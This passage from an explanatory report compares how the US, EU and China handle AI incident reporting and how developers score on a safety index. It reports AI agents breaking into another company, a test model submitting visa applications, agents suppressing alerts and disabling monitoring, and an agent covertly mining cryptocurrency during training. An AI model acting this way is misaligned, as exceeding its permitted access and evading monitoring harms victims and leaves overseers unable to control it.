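The lawsuit asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A judge might count violations differently, but the requests that could change OpenAI's behaviour are for court-ordered changes to its practices and the surrender of profits.

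The European Union's rules did somewhat better. OpenAI notified the authorities there. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover the next one. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation.

In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" after the break-in, as other labs reported similar behaviour by their models. Binding rules changed much less. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

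In October, shortly after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, the White House task force said that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents. The task force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to report (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) still wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

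OpenAI changed its practices faster than the government changed the rules. It isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. But in October, Boone notes, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In this case the American system was good at finding out what had happened but much slower to require anyone to prevent a repeat.

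### If it happened at a Chinese developer

Suppose that agents from a Chinese lab broke into another Chinese company. The victim would probably notice, as Hugging Face did, and under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, it would have only hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities. Beijing might therefore learn of the attack sooner than Washington would learn of a similar one in the United States. China also has a standard for responding to AI incidents, which sets four levels of severity and covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the standard does not explicitly address frontier risks, though officials could use the same channels for them.

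If a Chinese lab discovered a rogue agent, the public might not hear about it for a long time. In 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program that much of the internet relies on, and told the foreign foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. A lab that found a rogue agent would therefore have good reason to tell officials first and wait for their permission to say more.

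A smaller case has actually occurred in China. At the end of 2025, researchers connected to Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on an agent called ROME. While ROME was being trained, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, then traced the activity to the agent. Without being instructed to, it had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency.

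So Chinese researchers can publish embarrassing facts about their own models, at least when the damage stays mostly inside the company. But they chose what to reveal, the passage was a small part of a long paper, and it drew wide attention only in March 2026. No outside investigation like METR and Redwood's seems to have followed. If a Chinese AI agent attacked a foreign company, the victim could go public, as Hugging Face did, but officials could keep both companies quiet if the victim were Chinese. The lack of a publicly known Chinese break-in on that scale is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

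### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the broadest recent comparison of developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to early June 2026, and seven experts, including Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing a catastrophe with advanced AI.

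| Developer | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | C− | F | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
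| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages, so it is more useful to know which company made a model than which country it came from.

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which fits the emphasis on harmful content in China's compulsory tests. But all three Chinese companies failed on assessing dangerous abilities.

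The index partly measures openness, because a company that runs good tests but publishes nothing gets little credit. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral and xAI did not answer it.

Published safety policies show a clearer national difference. By late 2025, at least twelve companies had a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published one by June 2026. Some Chinese firms had promised to at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none had done so. DeepSeek was missing from the updated Chinese commitments presented that July. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published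 a detailed framework with Concordia AI and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. All the recent models it tested stayed below the framework's "red lines", at which a developer should stop.

Publishing a policy also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

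China requires tests before release that American companies mostly run voluntarily. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks China's compulsory registration and testing have not dramatically slowed innovation, and that Americans could learn from them. He also says that research on frontier safety is newer in China. Testing in the two countries also differs in emphasis. In July 2026, a centre under China's industry ministry began building a benchmark. It covers 31 risks under headings such as content safety, fairness and privacy, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Frontier labs in America put more effort into testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception.

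Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models directly, so it depends less on what companies publish. Its risk index combines how capable a model is in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards work. In the monitor's first year of results, the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then fell, which suggests that some Chinese developers had improved their safeguards.

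More recent findings have been worse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may account for some of the rise, because Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk monitor in July.

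Chinese developers sometimes hold back releases too. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In contrast, Axios' article on the same model, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026), described Chinese labs as forging ahead with open models while some American labs slowed their releases over security risks.

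Two other explanations fit Chinese companies' lower scores about as well as China's political system does. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips, and each chip they use for safety tests is one they can't use for training. They also release many models as open weights. A developer can't withdraw an open model or watch for misuse, and users can remove its safeguards. But anyone can test an open model without the developer's permission, which partly makes up for the lack of Chinese whistleblowers and lawsuits.

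Nine companies are too few to separate these causes statistically, and the unusual cases suggest different explanations. Mistral came last despite working under the European Union's strict rules. It releases open models and has far less money than the American giants, which suggests that resources and open release matter a lot. But xAI also failed, despite having an enormous supply of chips and a free press around it, so the people running a company must also matter. A rich Chinese company that keeps its best models closed would be a more useful comparison. ByteDance comes close, and Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, but the index doesn't grade the company.
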